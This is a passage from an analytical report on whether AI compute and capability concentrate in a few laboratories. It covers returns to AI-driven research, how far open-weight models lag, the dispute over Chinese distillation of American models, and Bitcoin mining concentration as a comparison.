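Even a laboratory with no new chips might keep accelerating if each improvement in its software made the next one come sooner. For this to happen, better software would have to speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding good ideas slowed it down. Researchers measure the balance between these effects with the returns to software, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

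Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling its efficiency doubles the research done each month. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1 ÷ r) times as much research as the one before, but the laboratory now works twice as fast. The time from one doubling to the next therefore changes by a factor of:

2^(1 ÷ r) ÷ 2

The doublings in efficiency come closer together when r is above 1 and spread out when it is below 1. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden used progress in computer vision to estimate r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the last, so the pace of progress doubles only after efficiency has grown 64-fold. At 3.6, each doubling takes 61 per cent as long, and progress accelerates quickly. At 0.4, each takes 2.8 times as long, and progress soon stalls.

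Their estimate is in the middle of those compared in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli objects to the assumption behind such estimates that enough mediocre researchers are equal to one brilliant one. The paper splits the condition in two. AI has to become cheaper to run fast enough, and it has to take over new kinds of research task fast enough, because otherwise the tasks left to people limit the pace of research.

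Tadepalli's central figures are 1.07 for the first and 3.45 for the second, and each has to exceed 1. Both exceed 1 in 49 per cent of simulations that draw the uncertain inputs at random. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are poor and estimates of how fast AI is becoming more efficient differ about tenfold. The calculation also leaves out the compute used for experiments, so it overstates the prospects if experiments are a bottleneck.

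Cunningham and colleagues examine how close the loop is to sustaining itself today. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7. They assume r is 1 and estimate that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so gaining one point takes an efficiency gain of about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 15). Acceleration can then sustain itself if each point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

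The best Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. If AI made research four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff estimated, productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. With METR's range of 1.4 to 2 times, it rose by only 2 to 4 per cent per point. On these figures the loop was well short of sustaining itself, but they are averages over a period in which the gain per point was rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, and it would hardly have made that change unless the models had become far more useful.

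A laboratory that uses AI to do AI research can pull ahead even if its progress never becomes explosive. If AI doubles the laboratory's pace once and the effect then levels off, the laboratory still moves twice as fast as a competitor that got no help.

### Can access to a model replace chips?

Using AI to do research is fairly cheap. OpenAI's median use costs $600 a day for each human researcher, or $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. A start-up with 20 researchers could match that for about $3 million a year. Even matching the heaviest tenth of users, at $7,000 a day, would cost it $35 million. Laboratories also pass on some of their efficiency gains to customers. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reported that the company's mid-range model, Terra, matched the older GPT-5.5 on intelligence tests at half the price.

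Experiments cost much more than AI researchers. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute, excluding the final training runs of its released models. That is 1,500 times the start-up's bill for AI researchers. The start-up can rent chips for its experiments instead of buying them, but the leading laboratories are the largest customers in the rental market.

Access to a good model is therefore enough for work that needs little compute. Intology improved small models this way, and the $18,000 safety experiment would fit a university budget. Open-weight models are good enough for much of this work, so outsiders could continue it if a laboratory withdrew or weakened its model.

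Access is probably not enough to compete at the frontier. Epoch AI concluded in April that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could narrow the gap by copying methods and training on stronger models' answers, but were unlikely to close it. It judged the benefit of using AI in research to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" then, but expected it to grow over the next few years and widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

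## Open-weight models from laboratories with less compute

A laboratory that releases a model's weights shares the result of its research with everyone who can run the model. Concentrated compute would matter much less if laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute could stay close to the frontier and kept releasing their models' weights.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests. The release made it look possible for a laboratory with less compute to compete with the leading ones, and it unsettled the stock market. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a tenth of its speculative estimate for o1.

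At the chip speeds and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, that much compute would cost $5 million to $22 million. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million is near the bottom of this range. It comes from the company's report on V3, the model R1 was built on, and excludes earlier experiments. R1 is therefore good evidence that a final training run can be cheap, but weaker evidence that a newcomer could build a comparable model for a few million dollars.

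### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days. It counts from the public release of the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight model on an index of many tests. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind at its release on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

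Government evaluators tend to find larger gaps. The *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* matched GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks with closed models released four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

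| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |

The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones, but by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident. On a well-known public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42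 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The two tests also require somewhat different skills, so tuning may not account for all of the wider gap on the unpublished test.

There is no clear trend over time either. UK AISI found that open-weight models trailed by six to ten months in hacking in 2025, so the gap in hacking has narrowed. On its general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026.

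All these figures compare models that the public can use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview at least ten weeks before the company sold anything comparable. If the same was true of Claude Fable 5.1, which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, Kimi was more than five months behind what Anthropic's researchers were using.

### Making up for missing chips

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be much further behind. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and all developers have access to the improvements, such a developer needs about 2.1 years to reach the leader's present level (ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1).

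Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about an eleventh of a speculative estimate for GPT-5. Six months of shared progress would have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.7. That leaves a factor of nearly seven to explain, though some of it may be error in the estimates.

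Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis examines three ways to save compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each can close the gap only if it helps laboratories with little compute more than those with a lot.

DeepSeek has devised several widely admired methods. MLA reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. GRPO scores each attempt at a practice task by comparing it with other attempts at the same task, so the developer doesn't need a second model to estimate how well each attempt should do. A shortage of chips encourages laboratories to develop methods that need less memory and computation, and a small laboratory loses less money when a risky training run fails.

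Richer laboratories, however, can test more ideas and outbid others for researchers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* puts the general pay gap between American and Chinese laboratories at about eight to one, and adds that researchers prefer places with compute to try out their ideas. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Google and OpenAI, which both have plenty of compute, produced the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and the first reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that richer laboratories probably have an advantage in invention.

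A laboratory can skip much of the search for a good method once another has shown that it works. Academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Their version used about half the compute and scored 80 per cent on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with far less compute.

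But rich laboratories can copy too. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method in about two weeks. Laboratories that publish their weights and methods are easier to learn from than the leading closed ones, which reveal less. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. Copying keeps followers in the race, but it probably does little to reduce a tenfold gap.

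Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the most promising of the three methods for a laboratory with little compute, because a leader has no stronger competitor to learn from. Strictly, distillation means training a small model on the probabilities a larger one assigns to every possible next token. Customers usually see only the finished text, but training on that also works.

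DeepSeek demonstrated this with R1. It took smaller Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had already trained, and trained them further on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The parameter counts include only the parameters a model uses for each token.

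| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The extra training was extraordinarily cheap. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the examples with the 32-billion-parameter model takes:

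6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about a five-thousandth of R1's training compute, and would cost roughly $900 to $4,300 to rent. The model got 87 to 97 per cent of R1's score on each test. Alibaba had already paid for the much longer training that taught Qwen language and general knowledge, so these savings apply only to the last stage of training.

The smallest model kept most of R1's ability on MATH but scored nearly two thirds lower than R1 on the harder AIME problems. On GPQA it scored only slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of tests, distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold but less than tenfold. A developer that looked only at MATH would conclude that the saving was much larger.

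Distillation also cannot replace a laboratory's own reinforcement learning. Qian cites an estimate that all training after the initial text-prediction stage used 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and is projected to use 55 per cent in late 2026. Followers will need more chips and practice tasks of their own to keep up.

### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

As training costs fall, more developers can reach a given level of performance. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this the access effect and contrast it with a performance effect, in which the same budget buys a better model. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

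Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a training run, a follower spends $10 million, and some useful ability takes $100 million to reach, so only the leader has it. If training becomes ten times as efficient, the follower gets the ability too, but the leader's $100 million now buys what would have cost $1 billion before, so the tenfold gap remains. This example favors the follower because it holds budgets constant and assumes that everyone gets the efficiency gain. In practice, leaders have been raising their budgets faster and keep some of their methods private.

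The leader's advantage shrinks when a task has a ceiling. By the early 2000s, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy, and extra compute improved accuracy very little after that. Language models have also reached a ceiling on some tasks. On CAISI's three tests of school-level competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 and the best American models all scored at least 95 per cent. A 2025 study, summarised by Clark in *Import AI 435*, found that open-weight models small enough to run locally accurately answered 88.7 per cent of everyday single questions. The best such models answered 23 per cent in 2023.

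Coding agents have no such ceiling in sight, but open-weight models have become useful for coding too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. A lag of a few months therefore matters less to users once open models are good enough for their work.

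A small advantage can still be decisive when people compete directly. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of automated trading, where a slightly faster program takes the profit, and litigation, where the aim is to beat the other side's argument. AI research is also partly this kind of contest.

### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens in breach of the American companies' terms, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the core of their development strategy,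 "not merely a supplement", and calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of this data.

DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass much of R1's ability to Qwen, so billions of tokens would be enough to matter. Anthropic had earlier alleged that three Chinese laboratories held 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens that way.

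Some details of the advisory are harder to accept. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. The agencies also allege that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June export order, the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Data gathered in that time could have improved the last stage of training but could hardly have been the main basis of the model.

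China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. It said that distillation is a neutral and common technique, and that American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models themselves. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* reports that the ministry also accused American AI companies of abusing their market power by putting overly broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly over computing power, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

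The ministry is right that distillation is common and that American companies do it too, but this does not answer the charge that Chinese companies used false accounts to get around terms that bound them. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that in July, Chinese officials said in private that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

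The agencies advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts and degrade the responses those accounts receive. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) explains that this includes sending suspected users to a weaker model without telling them. Anthropic withdrew a similar policy after criticism. An honest researcher flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know it.

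### What blocking distillation would do to the lag

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimate that effective barriers to distillation could widen the Chinese lag from between three and six months to about nine. This forecast will be difficult to check because the United States has also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad, which could widen the lag too. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips.

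The forecast seems moderate compared with Epoch AI's estimate of the value of distillation. If distillation makes training three times as efficient, and efficiency triples each year, losing it altogether would set a laboratory back by about a year. In the forecast, the lag grows by only three to six months, from between three and six months to nine. The smaller figure is plausible because Chinese laboratories would keep the answers they already have and could train on one another's open-weight models.

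The delay would affect everyone who builds on Chinese weights, including American companies. But Amazon's Ergo is about six months behind the frontier, so if the best Chinese models fell nine months behind, users could reduce the delay by switching to Ergo. That option lasts only as long as Amazon, or another company near the frontier, keeps releasing weights.

### Companies that open and close

Meta is the clearest example of the risk of relying on one company for open-weight models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its strongest model so far, for hosted access only, though it said it would eventually offer open versions of its new models.

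Some other companies have become more open, and others less. The Chinese search company Baidu had been committed to closed models but released weights after R1, citing DeepSeek's example. Alibaba has released many Qwen models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024, and offers the recent Qwen 4 only through its own service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai waited two weeks before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 so that selected security partners could test it. Licences also vary, even within one company. Epoch AI classes Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted in use, but its successor, Kimi K2.5, as unrestricted.

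Giving away weights makes more sense for a company that sells something else. Open-weight models need chips to run on, which helps explain why Nvidia is one of their largest backers. It makes its own open models, called Nemotron, and has invested in three American start-ups that release weights: Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab. Reflection raised more than $2 billion, and in October it released its first models with over 40 partners, including Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, PYMNTS reports. Nvidia's motive may outlast a chief executive's enthusiasm, but it depends on these models creating demand for Nvidia's chips.

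A small company can enter this market. Arcee AI, a start-up with about 30 staff, trained its Trinity Large model in 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, with a budget of roughly $20 million. That is about $12 per chip-hour, so the budget presumably covered much more than chip rental. Mint reports that the model trails Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on many leading tests.

Arcee found money harder to get than technical skill. Joe Floyd, an early investor who helped it raise funds, repeatedly heard other investors say they didn't want open models to succeed because that would hurt their stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI. Those two companies and xAI raised nearly two thirds of the $255.5 billion that went to AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2026. Concentrated ownership of the leading laboratories can therefore keep money from their competitors even when chips are available to rent.

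Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a way to make open-weight releases more dependable. American laboratories want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate against distillation and other threats. To get it, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. It would be hard to find models that are strong enough to attract users away from Chinese ones, safe to publish, and not a threat to the laboratories' own sales.

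### Permanent copies, rented chips

Moonshot cannot recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people have downloaded. But if it kept the weights of its next model private, those copies would fall further behind newer models each month, and their owners would have to find the compute to improve them.

Running the largest models also takes a lot of compute. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone fill 2,800 gigabytes, the memory of 35 H100 chips. CAISI used rented cloud servers with recent Nvidia chips to test even the smaller GLM-5.2. Models that fit on a home computer are much weaker. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B scores 20 on an index where Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65.

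Most users of the strongest open-weight models therefore depend on a company that hosts them. Because any host can offer the same weights, competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing, and a customer refused by one host can go to another. Fireworks, a specialist host, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March 2026. Even hosts this large have to buy or rent their chips in the same concentrated market as everyone else.

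## Bitcoin mining, an open computing race since 2009

Bitcoin is a digital currency that has attracted a vast number of specialised computers since 2009, although no company owns its network. Advocates of permissionless AI cite it as proof that published rules and a reward can gather hardware without a central owner. *AI, Crypto, and the Arms Race for Superintelligence*, published by Nockchain, a blockchain project with its own network to promote, argues that Bitcoin's method coordinates millions of computers without central command. Nockchain hopes to extend the method to all the computing people need, so that companies would have no reason to own huge data centres.

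Bitcoin is a good test of that hope because anyone can start mining without permission, whereas a program called the Authorizer decided which machines could enter the Pluralis-8B run. Even so, a few dozen miners have at times held half of the network's computing power.

### How proof of work pays for computation

Bitcoin keeps a public ledger of payments, and computers around the world hold copies of it. Somebody has to decide which payments to add next. A bank does this for its own accounts, but Bitcoin gives the job to the winner of a guessing contest, proof of work:

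1. A miner gathers recent payments into a block and attaches an arbitrary number.
2. The miner's machine puts a summary of the block through SHA-256, a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random.
3. If the result is below a target, the miner publishes the block and collects a reward. If not, the machine changes the arbitrary number and tries again.
4. Other computers repeat the winning calculation once, check that the payments follow the rules, and add the block to their copies.

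Nobody knows a faster method than guessing, so a miner with 1 per cent of the computing power wins about 1 per cent of the blocks.

Bitcoin's software aims for one block every ten minutes. After every 2,016 blocks, which should take 14 days, it changes the difficulty of the puzzle:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (14 days ÷ time the 2,016 blocks took)

Blocks arrived every 9 minutes 18 seconds on average in the second half of November 2026, so the difficulty rose 7.61 per cent, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). It had fallen 9.13 per cent two weeks earlier, after a period of slow blocks.

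Because of this adjustment, extra machines do not produce extra bitcoins for long. Each block pays 3.125 new bitcoins, or 450 a day at the intended pace, and payment fees recently added only 0.61 per cent. After the November adjustment, the difficulty corresponded to about 1,038,600 petahashes a second, where a petahash is 10¹⁵ guesses. A miner supplying one petahash a second could therefore expect:

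450 ÷ 1,038,600 ≈ 0.000433 bitcoins a day

The day's earnings were worth about $26. The same machines had earned 0.000466 bitcoins the day before. Their owner's income fell by 7 per cent because the network as a whole was guessing faster.

### Why an open contest favours the cheapest miners

A fixed prize should discourage miners from growing too large, because each machine they add lowers the earnings of the machines they already own. Arnosti and Weinberg (2018) showed in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly* that small differences in miners' costs easily outweigh this effect.

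Suppose the prize is worth 1 and miner i buys qᵢ units of computing power at a cost of cᵢ each. If all miners together buy Q units, then:

profit = qᵢ ÷ Q − cᵢ × qᵢ

Each miner buys until one more unit would add as much cost as income. Setting the derivative of profit to zero, and writing xᵢ for the miner's share qᵢ ÷ Q, gives:

(1 − xᵢ) ÷ Q = cᵢ, so xᵢ = 1 − cᵢ × Q

The shares of the m active miners must add up to 1, which means that m − Q × (sum of their costs) = 1. Writing c* for 1 ÷ Q, the result is:

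xᵢ = 1 − cᵢ ÷ c*, where c* = (sum of active miners' costs) ÷ (m − 1)

With three miners whose costs are 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, c* is 3.2 ÷ 2 = 1.6. The two cheaper miners each get 37.5 per cent and the third gets 25 per cent. In this model, a miner's profit equals the square of its share, so the third miner, with costs only 20 per cent higher, earns less than half as much as either competitor.

The value c* is also the threshold for entry. A newcomer's first unit of computing power brings in 1 ÷ Q, which equals c*, so anyone with a cost of 1.6 or more would lose money from the first machine and would stay out, even though no rule forbids entry. The threshold falls as low-cost miners join. With six miners at a cost of 1.0, it is 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2, and the miner with a cost of 1.2 has to leave.

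A miner whose costs are 20 per cent below those of any active competitor must therefore hold at least 20 per cent of all computing power. In one of Arnosti and Weinberg's examples, every miner's costs are less than twice the lowest, yet only seven take part, and the two with the lowest costs have more than two thirds of the market. But when all miners have equal costs, they have equal shares, regardless of how many there are. The model predicts concentration only when some miners have an advantage that others cannot copy.

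Size can itself be such an advantage. Large miners get discounts on machines and cool them more cheaply. They also lose fewer blocks when two miners finish at almost the same moment, because the network keeps only one of the two blocks and a large miner is more likely to find the next one and attach it to its own. Arnosti and Weinberg represent these gains by making rewards proportional to qᵢ raised to a power α above 1. If α is 1.1, a miner that invests ten times as much as another gets 12.6 times the reward, and at most 11 miners can survive:

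maximum number of miners = α ÷ (α − 1) = 1.1 ÷ 0.1 = 11

Incumbents can then keep out even a more efficient newcomer. Under the paper's formula, with α = 1.1, eleven established miners can deter an entrant whose costs are about 8 per cent lower than theirs, because the entrant would have to start large to break even.

The model leaves out a lot. Its miners buy machines only once, whereas real miners keep buying and selling them. The prize also keeps the same value however concentrated mining becomes, though a bitcoin might lose value if people feared that one miner was taking over.

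### From home computers to industrial mining

People mined Bitcoin at home on ordinary processors in 2009 and later on graphics cards. In January 2013 the Chinese company Canaan launched the first Avalon machine, built around a chip that did only Bitcoin's hash calculation. TheEnergyMag's *Estimating Bitcoin's Hashprice and ASIC Market Growth* (2025) describes this as the start of an era in which Chinese chip designers have dominated the supply of mining machines. Bitmain leads, and MicroBT has challenged it since 2019. A home computer can still mine under the same rules, but its electricity costs far more than the bitcoins it would earn on average.

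Once everyone could buy similar machines, the price of power accounted for a large part of the difference in miners' costs. Teraz.sk's *Bitcoin od začiatku októbra stratil takmer štvrtinu hodnoty* (2026), a statement from a mining company, calculates that a three-kilowatt machine would use €14.29 of electricity a day at Slovak household rates. In mid-November, one petahash a second earned $30.45 a day, so an efficient three-kilowatt machine, running at perhaps 0.3 petahashes a second, would have earned about $9. To cover its electricity bill, it would have needed power at less than 13 US cents a kilowatt-hour, before counting the price of the machine.

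Luck is another problem for small miners. Someone with one petahash a second has about one chance in a million of winning each block, and would wait 20 years on average for a reward. Mining pools solve this by combining many miners' work. Members send in their near misses, which are guesses that would have solved an easier puzzle, and the pool uses these to estimate how much work each member did. It then pays them steadily in proportion to that work, minus a fee. The pool's operator usually also chooses which payments go into the block.

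A pool operator need not own any mining machines. Foundry, the largest pool, does no mining itself and sells support services to its members, according to Fortune's *Bitcoin mining giant Foundry adds new pool for privacy focused Zcash* (2026). In pools, as with rented AI chips, one party can therefore own the machines while another controls their use.

### How concentrated mining has become

In *Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum Networks* (2018), Gencer, Basu and colleagues measured mining power over ten months from July 2016. The four largest Bitcoin miners held more than 53 per cent on average and 16 held about 90 per cent, though no miner exceeded 21 per cent in any week. Studies of this kind have mostly counted each pool as one miner, so they are weak evidence of who owns the machines.

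In *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, Makarov and Schoar (2021) traced rewards through the public ledger from the largest pools to their members. They found that the top 10 per cent of miners had 90 per cent of capacity and that the top 0.1 per cent, about 50 miners, had close to half. The real concentration may have been higher, because many miners collected their rewards at currency exchanges, where the researchers could not tell whether several accounts belonged to one owner.

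Concentration also moved with the price of Bitcoin. Between 2015 and 2017, fewer than 50 miners typically held half of mining capacity. That number reached 250 in early 2018, after a sharp rise in the price, and was below 50 again by the end of 2020. Makarov and Schoar infer that large miners stay while small ones enter and leave.

The contest model does not predict this pattern. If the prize halves, every miner in the model buys half as much and the shares stay the same. In practice miners have already paid for their machines, so when income falls, those with expensive electricity switch off first. This happened again in November 2026. *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026) reports a price of about $58,100, compared with an estimated average cash cost of $75,500 per bitcoin in the second quarter. Miners shut down older machines, while efficient sites with cheap power remained profitable.

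AI may be making mining less concentrated. Large mining companies have been converting sites to AI data centres, and small and medium-sized miners may be buying the machines they sell, according to Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026). Nobody knows how many of those machines have returned to the network.

Hashrate Index put the mining pool Foundry's share at 26.6 per cent and AntPool's at 21.0 per cent for a week in early October 2026. *Five Pools Dominate Bitcoin Mining* (In Bitcoin We Trust, 2026) cites an average combined share of 80.1 per cent for the five largest pools over the following weeks. D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization* puts the concentration index for pools at about 0.155 over the past year, which is equivalent to six or seven pools of equal size.

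D-Central, which sells mining equipment, also gives rough shares for chip makers in *Decentralization and innovation*. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026) gives shares by country. The chip maker and country indices below are calculated from these shares.

| What is counted | Largest shares | Concentration index | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Bitmain 55–65%, MicroBT 25–30%, Canaan 5–10% | About 0.44 | D-Central |
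| Countries | United States 37.4%, Russia 16.9%, China 12% | At least 0.18 | Bitcoinist |
| Pools | Foundry 26.6%, AntPool 21.0%, F2Pool 16.4%, ViaBTC 9.8% | About 0.16 | Hashrate Index |

As with AI chips, the manufacturers of mining machines are more concentrated than the companies that depend on them. Bitmain, the main supplier, also owns the mining pool AntPool, which competes with other pools for the work of Bitmain's customers.

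The pool figures may be too low. The Bitcoin developer b10c (2025) points out in *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* that AntPool and about ten smaller pools were sending miners nearly identical blocks to work on. The smaller pools were probably passing on AntPool's work under their own names. If so, six pools produced more than 95 per cent of blocks, and AntPool's group had about 40 per cent of computing power in early 2024.

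Miners outside the large pools still find blocks occasionally. EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026) counts 41 by 28 November, worth about $7.66 million. The network produced nearly 48,000 blocks in that time, so independent miners found fewer than one in a thousand.

### The defence: members can leave

Defenders of Bitcoin reply that a pool has less power than its share suggests. *In Bitcoin We Trust* explains that machine owners can switch to another pool, and that the computers that check the ledger will reject a block that breaks the rules, however much computing power produced it. A miner with a majority of the computing power could do serious harm by blocking payments or reversing recent ones, but could not spend other people's coins or increase its own reward.

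No miner has taken over Bitcoin's rules, although miners have had chances to test whether they could. Spark's *Bitcoin Hashrate Distribution* records only one instance of a pool passing 51 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power, GHash.io in 2014. After an outcry in which some members left, the pool promised to stay below 40 per cent. In 2021 the mining company Marathon announced a pool that would exclude payments involving addresses under US sanctions, but it dropped the policy two months later.

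The leaders also change. China had roughly 60 to 80 per cent of mining capacity for much of the period from 2015 to 2020. Makarov and Schoar found that when the Chinese province of Xinjiang lost electricity in April 2021, the world's mining capacity fell by more than 35 per cent. China banned mining soon afterwards, and the network recovered as miners moved abroad. Foundry, a newcomer that mined its first blocks at the end of 2020, became the largest pool about a year later, though the market stayed concentrated.

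The defence works better against open abuse than against quiet coordination. Members cannot punish a pool for something they have not noticed, and a miner who leaves AntPool may join a smaller pool that passes on AntPool's work. Pools such as Ocean let miners choose which payments to include in a block, but Ocean had less than 1 per cent of computing power when b10c examined the market. Weighting participants by stake instead of computation would not necessarily prevent concentration either. *How Does Stake Distribution Influence Consensus?* (Motepalli and Jacobsen, 2023) found heavy concentration in ten networks that use stake.

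### Where AI training differs

Bitcoin shows that a reward and a set of rules can attract hardware from strangers. But mining is unusually easy to divide among them, because each machine guesses independently, needs only a small job description and sends back a short answer. The company behind the Teraz.sk statement says satellite internet is enough at some sites. Machines training one model, however, have to exchange results constantly, and a slow machine can hold up the others. At two bytes per parameter, a single uncompressed set of corrections for the 8.6 billion parameters of Pluralis-8B would take up about 17 gigabytes.

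Checking work also takes far less computation in Bitcoin than in AI training. At the November difficulty, finding a block takes about 6 × 10²³ guesses on average, but anyone can verify the winning guess with one calculation. No comparably quick test proves that a stranger has trained part of a model honestly. The simplest check is to repeat the work, which doubles the computation. Repeating one contribution in 20 adds only 5 per cent, but a participant who submits a single false result then has a 95 per cent chance of going undetected. An AI network therefore has to do more checking, rely on penalties, or restrict who may join.

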